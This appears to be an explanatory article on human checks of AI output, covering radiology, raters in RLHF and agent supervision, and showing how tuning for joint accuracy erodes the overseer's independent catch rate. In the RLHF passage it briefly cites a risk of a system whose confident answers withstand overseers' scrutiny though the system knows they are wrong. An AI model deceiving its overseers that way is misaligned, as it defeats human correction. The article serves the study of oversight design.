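# How tuning a human-plus-AI system for accuracy affects the independence of the human check

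## What a human check on an AI is, and what makes it independent

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence have a person, the overseer, check its output. For example, a radiologist reviews scans that software has already analysed, a fact-checker reviews a chatbot's draft, or a contractor grades a model's answers so that its developer can train it further. This check relies on the overseer using her own judgment, so that she catches some of the AI's errors. Engineers also adjust the screen, the training and the written instructions so that the overseer and the AI together are right more often. These changes can improve their joint accuracy while making her judgment less independent of the AI's.

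Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, on which software has already marked a small dense patch. She finds the patch suspicious and recalls the woman for further tests. How much her agreement adds to the software's finding depends on how she reached it. She might have picked out the patch even without the mark, in which case she and the software reached the same finding separately. She might have overlooked the patch at first and recognised a tumour only once the mark drew her eye to it. Or she might have had doubts and deferred to the software. In all three cases, the hospital's record shows a positive result from both the software and the radiologist.

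Radiology residents reported more than one of these routes in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, where they regraded mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed to something they had missed, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their stated confidence and not the grade, trust in the AI was the main reason. Extra confidence gained this way is weak evidence that the resident re-examined the image.

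### Operators, raters and clinicians

The oldest version of the human check is the operator who watches an automated process, in a chemical plant or a cockpit, and steps in when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of why this is hard. Designers automate because they think the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, including watching the automation. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Skills also fade with disuse, so the person who must take over in an emergency is out of practice when the situation demands more skill than usual. And if the computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the operator has no clear standard for rejecting one. Bainbridge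 called this "an impossible task". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, keep her word "irony" for any solution that worsens the problem it should reduce.

Operators also supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a computer without waiting for instructions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because reviewers of finished output miss errors and no test beforehand can cover every sequence of actions. Designers in this setting mostly tune the display and the alarms. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting an agent's steps. A team that measured only speed or user confidence would have judged the redesigned display a success, because people found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but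 their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

A rater checks the model's answers earlier, while the model is still in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way of turning raters' judgments into changes in a model. In a common form, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score, which tends to be higher for the answers raters preferred. (In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the reward model's score, so only the difference between the scores matters.) The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, and uses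 the reward model in place of raters to judge a great many answers that no person reads.

Raters' random mistakes largely average out, but the reward model learns the mistakes that many raters share. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model reproduces that preference, and the language model becomes more likely to give confident wrong answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists among the risks a system whose confident answers withstand overseers' scrutiny even though the system knows, in a deliberately broad sense of the word, that they are wrong.

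Developers tune the instructions raters get, the AI help they see on the screen and the rule for combining their votes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, for example, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave some raters candidate answers from a model and gave others a task that a model had split into parts and partly filled in. The researchers then scored the most common answer among three raters against a reference standard, the answer that a study treats as true.

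Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A hospital or manufacturer can change the threshold at which the software marks a finding, when the mark appears, or how staff are trained. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews trials that measured cancers found per thousand women screened, cancers that surfaced between two screenings, reading workload, and the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. These measures all describe the doctor and software together. For example, a cancer that surfaces between screenings may be one that the pair missed, but the count doesn't show whether the doctor would have seen it when reading alone.

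### Procedural, statistical and informational independence

A human check on an AI can be independent in at least three senses, and designers who achieve one often assume they have achieved the others.

A human check is procedurally independent if the person forms and records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, which makes the judgment blind. Software can enforce this order. For example, the document-review tool that *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes shows reviewers the AI's evaluation only after they have completed their own.

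A person's and an AI's judgments are statistically independent when, among cases with the same true answer, both err on the same cases no more often than chance would produce. Raw agreement is not a sign of dependence, because two good judges agree most of the time simply by both being right. When they check films for cancer, for example, their errors have to be compared separately for patients with cancer and healthy patients. If both judges find cancers harder than healthy films, their errors will be concentrated among the cancers, and a pooled count will show a link even if there is none within either group.

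A person has informational independence when she holds evidence that the AI lacks, such as what the patient told her in the consulting room.

Blind judgment does not guarantee that errors fall in different places. Two readers who never confer can still miss the same faint tumour, because it is faint for both of them. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked this out for mammography software. They preferred, in principle, a procedure in which the reader examines the films alone before looking at the software's marks, since it better protects her from bias. Even so they did not expect her misses to be independent of the software's, and they wrote the chance that both overlook a cancer as a sum:

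P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the films that are hard for the software are also hard for the reader. Suppose that 80 of 100 cancers are plain and 20 are faint. The software misses 2 of the plain ones and 8 of the faint ones, or 10 per cent overall. The reader, working blind, misses 8 plain and 12 faint, or 20 per cent overall. If their misses were unrelated, we would expect both to miss 2 of the 100 cancers. But on the faint films their miss rates are 40 and 60 per cent, so we would expect both to miss nearly 5 of those cancers, and the plain films bring the total to 5. Even with perfect blinding, the pair misses two and a half times as many cancers as their overall miss rates suggest.

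Software engineers have found the same effect. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some inputs, eight programs failed at once.

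Errors can also be statistically independent without a blind procedure. Strigini and his co-authors imagine readers who have come to distrust the software so completely that they ignore its marks. If the software's misses come from dust on the scanner, which falls on easy and hard films alike, such a reader's errors will coincide with the software's only by chance, even though she sees every mark before deciding and has no evidence beyond the film they both use.

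A human checker can have extra evidence and not use it. For example, a radiologist may know from talking to a patient that an old operation left a scar where the software has marked the image. If she has already seen the mark and defers to it, she repeats the software's error despite having information it lacks. Sánchez suggests that clinicians can draw out a patient's social circumstances and wishes for care, while software has only digitised data, but he calls this a hypothesis that no direct comparison has established.

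Statistical independence is the kind that matters for catching errors. Blind judgment, private evidence and organisational separation can all help produce it, but none is certain to. Engineering standards have long relied on organisational separation, such as using a different team or supplier. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two organisations with separate management and finances can still share blind spots if both build on the same underlying model. He treats independence as a property of a pair, so the same checker may be independent of one system and correlated with another. He adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. That is true by definition in the procedural sense, but an auditor has to measure how far her errors then follow the machine's.

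### Whole-system accuracy, q0 and q1

Suppose the software is right on 900 of 1,000 scans and wrong on 100. The radiologist has the last word, and she is right on 882 of the 900 and on 40 of the 100. Whole-system accuracy is the share of cases on which the final decision is right, here 922 in 1,000, or 92.2 per cent. The catch rate, q0, is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person's judgment is right: 40 per cent. Her accuracy where the AI is right, q1, is 98 per cent. Shi and colleagues write the two rates as conditional probabilities, with A for the AI's answer and H for the human's, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

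q0 = Pr(H = 1 | A = 0)  
q1 = Pr(H = 1 | A = 1)

The accuracy of the human judgments is the sum of the two rates, weighted by how often the AI is wrong and right. This equals the accuracy of the whole system only where the person makes the final decision. Under hybridisation, a rule combines separately made human and AI judgments, so the final decision can differ from the person's. In the rating work that Shi and colleagues study, the AI's "answer" may be a verdict on another system, for instance that an agent's plan is safe, in which case q0 covers the plans that the AI has misjudged.

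Among cases of one kind, statistical independence means that q0 equals q1, so the person does as well where the AI fails as where it succeeds. A gap of 98 against 40 rules that out but doesn't show the cause. The marks may have swayed her, or the 100 scans the software got wrong may simply be hard. Strigini and colleagues, who also split readers' failures by whether the machine had failed or succeeded, warned that a large gap can arise even where the machine's output has no effect on the reader.

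### Over-reliance, automation bias and complacency

Blind readings of the same scans would help to separate the two causes. If the radiologist's own blind reading would have been right on 25 of the 60 software errors she let through, those 25 are cases of over-reliance, in which she accepted the AI's wrong answer although her own judgment would have been right. She would have missed the other 35 even without the software. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, as when she first reads a scan as normal and keeps to that reading after the software correctly marks a tumour.

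*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines both errors this way, using the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance more loosely, as accepting any incorrect advice, so all 60 cases would count. The narrower definition is more useful to a designer because it counts only the 25 errors caused by showing her the software's answer. Over-reliance is not always the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help passed up correct advice more often than they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

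Automation bias is the habit of following an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can cause over-reliance, which is an outcome one can count. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s. *Automation bias*, a study of airline cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to omission errors, such as overlooking a fault because no warning came on, and commission errors, such as shutting down a healthy engine in response to a false warning. Skitka found both in laboratory flight tasks, reported to NASA in *Automation*. Participants with an automated aid performed better overall than those without one, but they missed far more of the few events that the aid failed to announce. They also followed most of its wrong directives,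 though they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

Complacency is monitoring too little. An operator whose plant has run smoothly for months stops looking at the gauges, much as Bainbridge predicted. Complacency overlaps with automation bias in omission errors, where the person never saw the contrary evidence. But a commission error can involve automation bias without complacency, since a person may read the gauges and still give the aid's directive more weight. The two therefore need different remedies. An alarm or a rest break may restore attention, but it will not change how someone weighs evidence she has already seen.

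Justified trust differs from automation bias and complacency, though it can look the same from outside. Raees and Papangelis separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They hold that reliance is appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without meeting that test. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* summarises earlier work by Lee and colleagues that makes a similar point, that operators need to understand what a system can and cannot do, which is not the same as trusting it more. A radiologist may know from good evidence that the software is better than she is at spotting tiny calcium deposits, and so follow it every time on that task. This may well be the most accurate policy open to her, but her q0 on those films is zero,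 so she provides no check on the software there.

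## Decide whether the human is there to raise accuracy or to catch the AI's errors

A hospital may have a radiologist work alongside its diagnostic software because it wants as few wrong diagnoses as possible, or because it wants someone to notice when the software fails. These aims often call for different designs. The designer should choose the aim before adjusting anything, because a change that raises accuracy can weaken the check in ways the accuracy figures don't show.

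### The accuracy identity and the break-even rule

Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Where the person has the last word, whole-system accuracy is

accuracy = a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0

Suppose a new screen or training course raises q1 by an amount d1 and lowers q0 by d0. Accuracy then changes by a·d1 − (1 − a)·d0, so the change pays whenever

a > d0 / (d0 + d1)

With a good AI, even a large drop in q0 can pass this test. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a gain of one percentage point in q1 offsets a drop of nine points in q0.

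In an invented example, an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right. A person first works alone. Engineers then show her the AI's answers and tune the screen and her training until the final decisions score well.

| | Person alone | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 900 cases the AI got right | 740 | 882 |
| Right, of the 100 cases the AI got wrong | 60 | 25 |
| Accuracy of her decisions | 80.0% | 90.7% |
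| Catch rate (q0) | 60% | 25% |
| Disagreements with the AI | 220 | 43 |
| Disagreements where the AI was wrong | 60 | 25 |

Her disagreement works as an alarm for AI errors. After tuning, it misses 75 of the AI's 100 errors, up from 40 when she worked alone. But 58 per cent of her disagreements now point to a real error, up from 27 per cent, so a manager who reviews her overrides will see fewer false alarms and may conclude that the check has improved.

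Her agreement is also weaker evidence that the AI is right. When she judged alone, the AI was wrong on 40 of the 780 cases where they agreed, or 5.1 per cent. After tuning, it is wrong on 75 of 957, or 7.8 per cent. The AI's overall error rate is 10 per cent, so her agreement used to about halve the chance that the AI was wrong and now reduces it by less than a quarter.

In this example q1 rose by about 16 points and q0 fell by 35, so tuning breaks even when the AI is about 69 per cent accurate. If a new scanner or a different group of patients lowers the AI's accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, and q0 and q1 stay the same, the benefit of tuning falls from 10.7 points to 5.6. At 60 per cent, the person is right on 68.8 per cent of cases with tuning and 73.3 per cent without it. In practice q0 and q1 would change too. She might catch more of the new errors if they were obvious, and fewer if they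 were subtle. The break-even point also applies to each kind of case separately, so tuning can raise overall accuracy while lowering it on a rare disease that the AI reads badly.

The break-even rule also treats all errors as equally serious. Tuning gained 142 right answers and lost 35 catches, so it does more harm than good if a missed AI error is more than about four times as serious as a right answer wrongly overturned. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, argue that when rare errors can be extremely serious, as in radiology and bail decisions, a person who reduces the number of such errors may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average.

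### Why tuning tends to raise agreement

The example has a general argument behind it:

1. Designers keep the changes that raise whole-system accuracy.
2. The AI is right more often than the person.
3. The person cannot easily tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.
4. So the changes that designers keep will mostly make her agree with the AI more often, both where it is right and where it is wrong.

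Of the 220 cases on which she and the AI disagreed when she worked alone, the AI was right on 160 and she was right on 60. If training simply makes her give way more often, without improving her judgement of when to do so, she gains 160 right answers for every 60 she loses. Giving way on half the disagreements adds 50 right answers, and giving way on all of them adds 100. She would then score 900, the same as the AI, with a catch rate of zero. In general, giving way on a random share of disagreements raises accuracy by that share multiplied by the gap between the AI's accuracy and her own. This helps only if the AI is more accurate than she is. If it were right on 75 per cent of cases and she on 80, giving way at random would lower the score.

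The tuned person in the example did somewhat better than that. If she changed her answers only to match the AI's, she switched on 89 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 58 per cent of those where it was wrong. She got seven more cases right than the AI because she had a modest ability to tell when it was wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues noted that many of the experiments they analysed used a single measure of overall accuracy. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a team's total accuracy can rise by the same amount whether people accept more of the correct advice or become better at telling good advice from bad. Designers don't have to rely on total accuracy alone. If they also tracked q0, or weighted errors by their cost, they would reject some of the changes that a total score favours.

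Whether adding a person to an AI improves performance depends on which of them does better alone, and that varies by task. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using Hedges' g to express differences in average performance in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was stronger (g = 0.46).

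One of those studies shows the contrast in two tasks run with the same design. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, people will tend to have more trouble spotting the AI's errors on tasks where the AI is more accurate than they are.

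Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. However, the same pattern appeared in research on generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search that literature and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). On decision tasks, the AI alone significantly outperformed people alone. The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 results, since few experiments also tested the AI by itself, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Both analyses measure overall performance, so they don't show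 whether the people who made a stronger AI's results worse overall also caught some of its worst errors.

People often do a poor job of telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), for example, clinicians followed poor advice about as readily as good advice. But of the three premises, this is the one that good design can change, and changing it can raise both accuracy and the catch rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out the range of accuracy that is possible at each level of reliance. By the same reasoning, a person who overrides a 90-per-cent-accurate AI on 43 cases in 1,000 could be anywhere from 85.7 per cent accurate, if every override were a mistake, to 94.3 per cent, if every one were right. The range narrows as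 overrides become rarer, and someone who never overrides can only match the AI.

Some designs that look sensible do not help people catch the AI's errors. Mishra and colleagues had 240 participants judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessment from each source, which might have alerted them when the two conflicted. This display made them follow the AI more often when the assessments agreed and had no effect when they conflicted. But agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen cases so that it was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. The display made the advice more persuasive without making errors easier to detect. With an AI of that accuracy, such a display would still raise overall accuracy as long as q0 fell by less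 than three points for each point that q1 rose.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI's explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, which would explain why some designs succeed. For example, working out whether a maze has a way through may take a long time, but if the AI highlights a path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check is limited, because a faulty path does not prove that no other path exists. Of the studies Fok and Weld reviewed, the five that clearly achieved complementarity through explanations all allowed this kind of check. Most of the others showed which features had influenced the AI, such as the words behind its verdict on a review, and that doesn't settle whether the verdict is correct. Many medical and legal judgments have no quick test, and for these the premise is much harder to overturn.

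### When deferring is the rational choice

Research on alarms in factories, cockpits and power plants produced a detailed formal model of a person paired with a machine. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the operator and the alarm as two detectors, each with imperfect evidence about whether something is wrong. The noise in their evidence is partly correlated, as it would be if both relied on the same faulty gauge. The alarm sounds when its evidence passes a threshold. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm by itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the operator's monitoring strategy interacts with the threshold. They proposed setting the alarm with the operator's workload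 in mind, which is itself a way of tuning for whole-system performance.

In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) varied whether a person and an alarm received independent, partly independent or dependent information. The more dependent the information was, the worse the pair became at telling faults from normal operation. In the more dependent conditions, which the researchers thought were closer to real life, the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

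Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out what a rational operator should do with an alarm. She should demand less evidence of her own after it sounds and more when it stays silent. Let K be the strength of evidence she would need without the alarm, expressed as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable her evidence is if there is a fault than if there isn't. Bayes' theorem gives the new requirements:

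after an alarm: K × P(alarm | no fault) / P(alarm | fault)  
after silence: K × P(silence | no fault) / P(silence | fault)

For example, a radiologist might be right on 80 per cent of films alone and the software on 90 per cent, each doing equally well on tumours and healthy films. Suppose that half the films show a tumour, that both kinds of error are equally harmful, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that her errors are statistically independent of the software's. She should overrule the software only when her own evidence favours the other answer by more than nine to one. If she follows this rule perfectly, she will be right on 98 per cent of the films the software gets right and on only 32 per cent of those it gets wrong. Her overall accuracy will be 91.8 per cent, better than either alone, and she will overrule the software on about 46 films in 1,000.

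This is the best argument against treating a low override rate as a sign of bias. The tuned person in the earlier example overrode the AI 43 times in 1,000, and an ideal reasoner in a similar position would do so about as rarely. Some of the AI errors she lets through are unavoidable under a policy that is right far more often than it is wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of judging reliance. Her reliance is appropriate in the "outcome-graded" sense only if she accepts the AI's answer when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, and in the "strategy-graded" sense if following the AI was the better policy given what she could know at the time. By the strategy-graded standard, a person who always defers to a clearly better AI may have nothing to correct in how she relies on it.

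*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a way to test for real mistakes in relying on an AI. It compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and with a second who must also follow the AI as often as the people did. The difference in performance between the two decision-makers is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Any further loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

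Laboratory studies also suggest that people often defer too little to a good AI. Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments found that people gave valid aids too little weight and worthless ones too much. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), people judged whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The researchers compared their performance with seven models of teamwork, which ranged from weighting both parties' evidence ideally to settling disagreements by a coin flip. Performance was closest to that of the two least efficient models. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants who had a higher opinion of a face-matching algorithm did better when using it, and human intervention tended to make performance worse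 than the algorithm's alone.

A designer who wants only accuracy can encourage deference. But deference removes the separate signal, even when it is rational. The ideal radiologist has already used the software's answer to reach her own, so her answer is not independent evidence. If she read the films without seeing the software's answers, the software would be wrong on 2.7 per cent of the films where the two agreed. When she makes ideal use of its answers, her decisions are more accurate, but her agreement is weaker evidence that the software is right, because it is wrong on 7.1 per cent of the films where they agree.

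Her rule also depends on knowing how accurate the software is. If she keeps demanding nine-to-one evidence after its accuracy falls below about 72 per cent, she will do worse than she would have done alone. She would have to notice the decline to know that she should stop deferring, but she now overrules only a third of the software's errors. Rational deference is therefore safer where someone else regularly measures the AI's accuracy than where only the overseer would find out that it had changed.

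### Shared evidence and double-counting

Unlike the ideal radiologist, real people may not know how much their evidence overlaps with the software's. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's opinion as new evidence even though it rests partly on what she has already seen.

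In their model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues, or "cues", that bear on a yes-or-no question. Each adds up the evidence into a log-likelihood ratio, a number that is positive if the evidence favours yes and negative if it favours no, and that lies further from zero the stronger the evidence is. Call these numbers ℓH for the human and ℓA for the AI. The person answers according to the sign of

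wH·ℓH + wA·ℓA

The weights depend on five quantities. Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Capability, τH or τA, measures how much evidence each party has. (Working alone, a party is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) Awareness, α, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the overlap to 1 for someone who allows for it fully. Trust, β, multiplies the AI's weight, so a value below 1 means that she discounts its advice. The weights are

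wH = (τH − τA·α·λ) / (τH − τA·α²·λ²)  
wA = β·τH·(1 − α·λ) / (τH − τA·α²·λ²)

If someone ignores the overlap completely, α is 0 and these reduce to 1 and β. She gives the AI's evidence the same weight whether it is all new to her or all familiar.

Counting the same evidence twice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the right answer is yes, and positive values favor yes. The person has a private cue worth +1.5 and a misleading cue worth −1.0, so alone she reaches +0.5 and answers correctly. The AI has the same misleading cue and a weak new one worth +0.1, for a total of −0.9. If she adds the two totals, she gets −0.4 and switches to the wrong answer because she has counted the misleading cue twice. Counting each cue once would have given +0.6, slightly more than she reached alone, because the AI's new cue pointed the right way.

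For people who neglect overlap completely, Kong and colleagues divide all possible pairings into three regions, according to who is most accurate. In the impairment region it is the person alone, in the complementarity region it is the person with the AI, and in the automation region it is the AI alone. As the AI's capability rises, the boundaries come at

impairment to complementarity: τA = τH·(β + 2λ − 2) / β  
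complementarity to automation: τA = τH·(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

Impairment occurs only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. As overlap grows, the two boundaries move closer together, and they meet when the AI adds nothing to what the person already knows. More trust raises both boundaries. It makes a weak, redundant AI more harmful but a strong one more useful. A person who neglects overlap may therefore do better to trust a weak AI slightly less than its accuracy justifies.

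Within the impairment region, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. One example is a person who is right 76 per cent of the time alone, fully trusts the AI and already has 90 per cent of its cues. As the AI improves from guesswork to 65 per cent accuracy, it mostly gives her more evidence she already has, which she counts twice, and her accuracy falls to 75.1 per cent. She gets back to 76 per cent only when the AI is right about 74 per cent of the time, and once the AI reaches about 77 per cent, it is more accurate than the team. The loss here is less than one percentage point, though it approaches three if she gives the AI double weight. Double-counting matters more for the catch rate than for total accuracy, because the errors it adds are ones the AI has also made.

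*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier, more general model from the same group. In this model, the benefit of an AI's advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for using it badly. The advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. The effect of improving the AI depends on how much its information overlaps with the person's. When the overlap is low, the best arrangement changes from the person using the AI's advice to automation, where the AI decides alone. When it is intermediate, there is first a stage at which it would be better to hide the advice from the person. When it is high, the best arrangement changes directly from the person deciding alone to automation, and assistance from the AI is never the best option. If the AI keeps improving and people do not learn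 to use it better, automation always becomes the best option eventually.

There is some evidence that professionals double-count information. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, summarises a discussion in which the economist Alex Moehring described a study of several hundred radiologists. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet those with access to it did about as well on average as those without. They gave its predictions too little weight and also failed to allow for the information that they and the AI both had. Moehring concluded that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist lacks, can sometimes make a better team. Kong and colleagues likewise recommend training the AI to supply what people miss. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations management, added that a better AI can also weaken the check because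 employers have to pay more to keep people looking for errors as they become rarer.

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and again after seeing an AI's response. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. With the stronger AI, GPT-4o, the assisted workers reached 85.1 per cent and the AI alone 88.4, which puts the pairing in the automation region. With the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b, the assisted workers and the AI alone both scored about 79 per cent. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to be about 86 per cent to cause impairment, meaning that people do worse with the AI than alone. The researchers estimated overlaps of only 7 and 13 per cent. The data therefore show that workers lost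 accuracy by under-using a good AI, but cannot confirm that double-counting causes impairment. Overlap was higher in mathematics, at about 20 per cent, than in physics or moral reasoning, so a designer shouldn't apply an estimate from one subject to another.

The researchers also simulated better-calibrated trust. When a worker's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the simulated rule followed the AI 92 per cent of the time, where real workers had done so 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points. For a quiz that is a clear improvement. For a safety check it would mean keeping the worker's own answer in 8 per cent of disagreements where it used to be 30, and the accuracy figure would not show how many catches went with them. (The same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with Llama, probably because workers could judge that AI's reasoning as well as its answer.)

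### Designing for one aim or the other

If the aim is accuracy, the human-plus-AI system should be compared with the AI alone. In the 1,000-case example, the tuned person gets many more cases right than the 800 she gets unaided, but only seven more than the AI's 900. An organisation might reasonably decide that this gain isn't worth her time, and have her concentrate on the kinds of case where she is more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the easier comparison, with the person alone, where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. An organisation in that position should still record how little the person changes, so that nobody later mistakes her presence for an effective check.

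If the aim is to catch errors, the designer should score q0 directly and need not let the person make the final decision. Her unaided decisions are 80 per cent accurate, so they are a poor substitute for the AI's, but they are valuable for showing which cases to recheck. Suppose a second reviewer settles every case on which she and the AI disagree, and is always right. The only remaining errors would be the cases both she and the AI got wrong. Her unaided judgments would leave 40 of these, for an accuracy of 96 per cent, while her tuned judgments would leave 75, for an accuracy of 92.5 per cent.

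Reviewing her unaided disagreements with the AI takes 220 reviews instead of 43, and real reviewers make mistakes. To beat the tuned person's 90.7 per cent, the reviewer would have to be right on at least 168 of the 220, or 76 per cent. Siding with the AI every time would be right on 73 per cent, so the reviewer needs to be only slightly better than that. But a reviewer who sees which answer came from the AI, and has learned that the AI is usually right, may well side with it every time. The system would then be right on only the 900 cases that the AI gets right by itself, despite the work of two people.

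## Measure how independent the check is before changing anything

To find out whether a new screen or training course has weakened a human check, an organisation needs to know how often people caught the AI's errors before the change. It usually cannot work this out later. The system's logs hold only the decisions people made after seeing the AI's answer, and after a year of working with the AI, even the judgments they make without seeing its answer may have changed.

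A baseline study takes five steps:

1. Fix the version of the AI and record its answers on a set of cases like those it will meet in use.
2. Get a reference standard for every case from a source that has seen neither the AI's answers nor the overseers'.
3. Have overseers judge the cases blind.
4. Count the cases on which both were right, only the AI was right, only the person was right, and neither was right. Count them separately for each true answer, such as cancers and healthy films.
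5. Have overseers judge the same cases with the tuned screen and count again, using the AI answers from the first step.

The errors that the person and the AI share are the hardest to count. If neither of them flags a tumour, nobody orders a biopsy, and the hospital may record the case as a correct negative. Suppose a radiologist catches 60 of the AI's 100 errors and shares the other 40, but follow-up uncovers only 20 of those 40. Her catch rate will appear to be 75 per cent (60 of 80) instead of 60 per cent. The reference standard therefore has to cover cases that both of them passed as normal.

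The study also needs enough AI errors. If people catch 60 errors out of 100, the 95 per cent margin of error on q0 is about 10 percentage points either way, and with 20 errors it is about 21. If the AI is wrong in one case in a hundred, people would have to read about 10,000 cases blind to cover 100 errors. They can read fewer if researchers take known AI errors from an archive and add a sample of the AI's right answers. Researchers can estimate both q0 and q1 from this set, because each describes only one kind of case. But people may look harder when they notice that errors are common, so this estimate of q0 may be too high.

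### Three measures from one table

This section uses the same invented example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases as the previous section. For simplicity, suppose the true answer is yes in half the cases and the results are the same for both answers.

| | Blind | With the tuned screen |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person right | 740 | 882 |
| AI right, person wrong | 160 | 18 |
| AI wrong, person right | 60 | 25 |
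| AI wrong, person wrong | 40 | 75 |
| Catch rate (q0) | 60% | 25% |
| Excess joint error | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Phi | 0.17 | 0.75 |

Excess joint error is the rate at which both are wrong, minus the rate we would expect if their errors were unrelated:

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(AI wrong) × P(person wrong)

In the blind readings, excess joint error is 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The person and the AI share 40 errors, where chance would produce 20. Excess joint error also equals a(1 − a)(q1 − q0), where *a* is the AI's accuracy, so anyone who used an enriched set can calculate it from q0, q1 and the AI's normal accuracy.

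Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables, here whether the AI erred and whether the person erred. It divides the excess joint error by the product of the two variables' standard deviations:

phi = excess joint error / √(P(AI wrong) × P(AI right) × P(person wrong) × P(person right))

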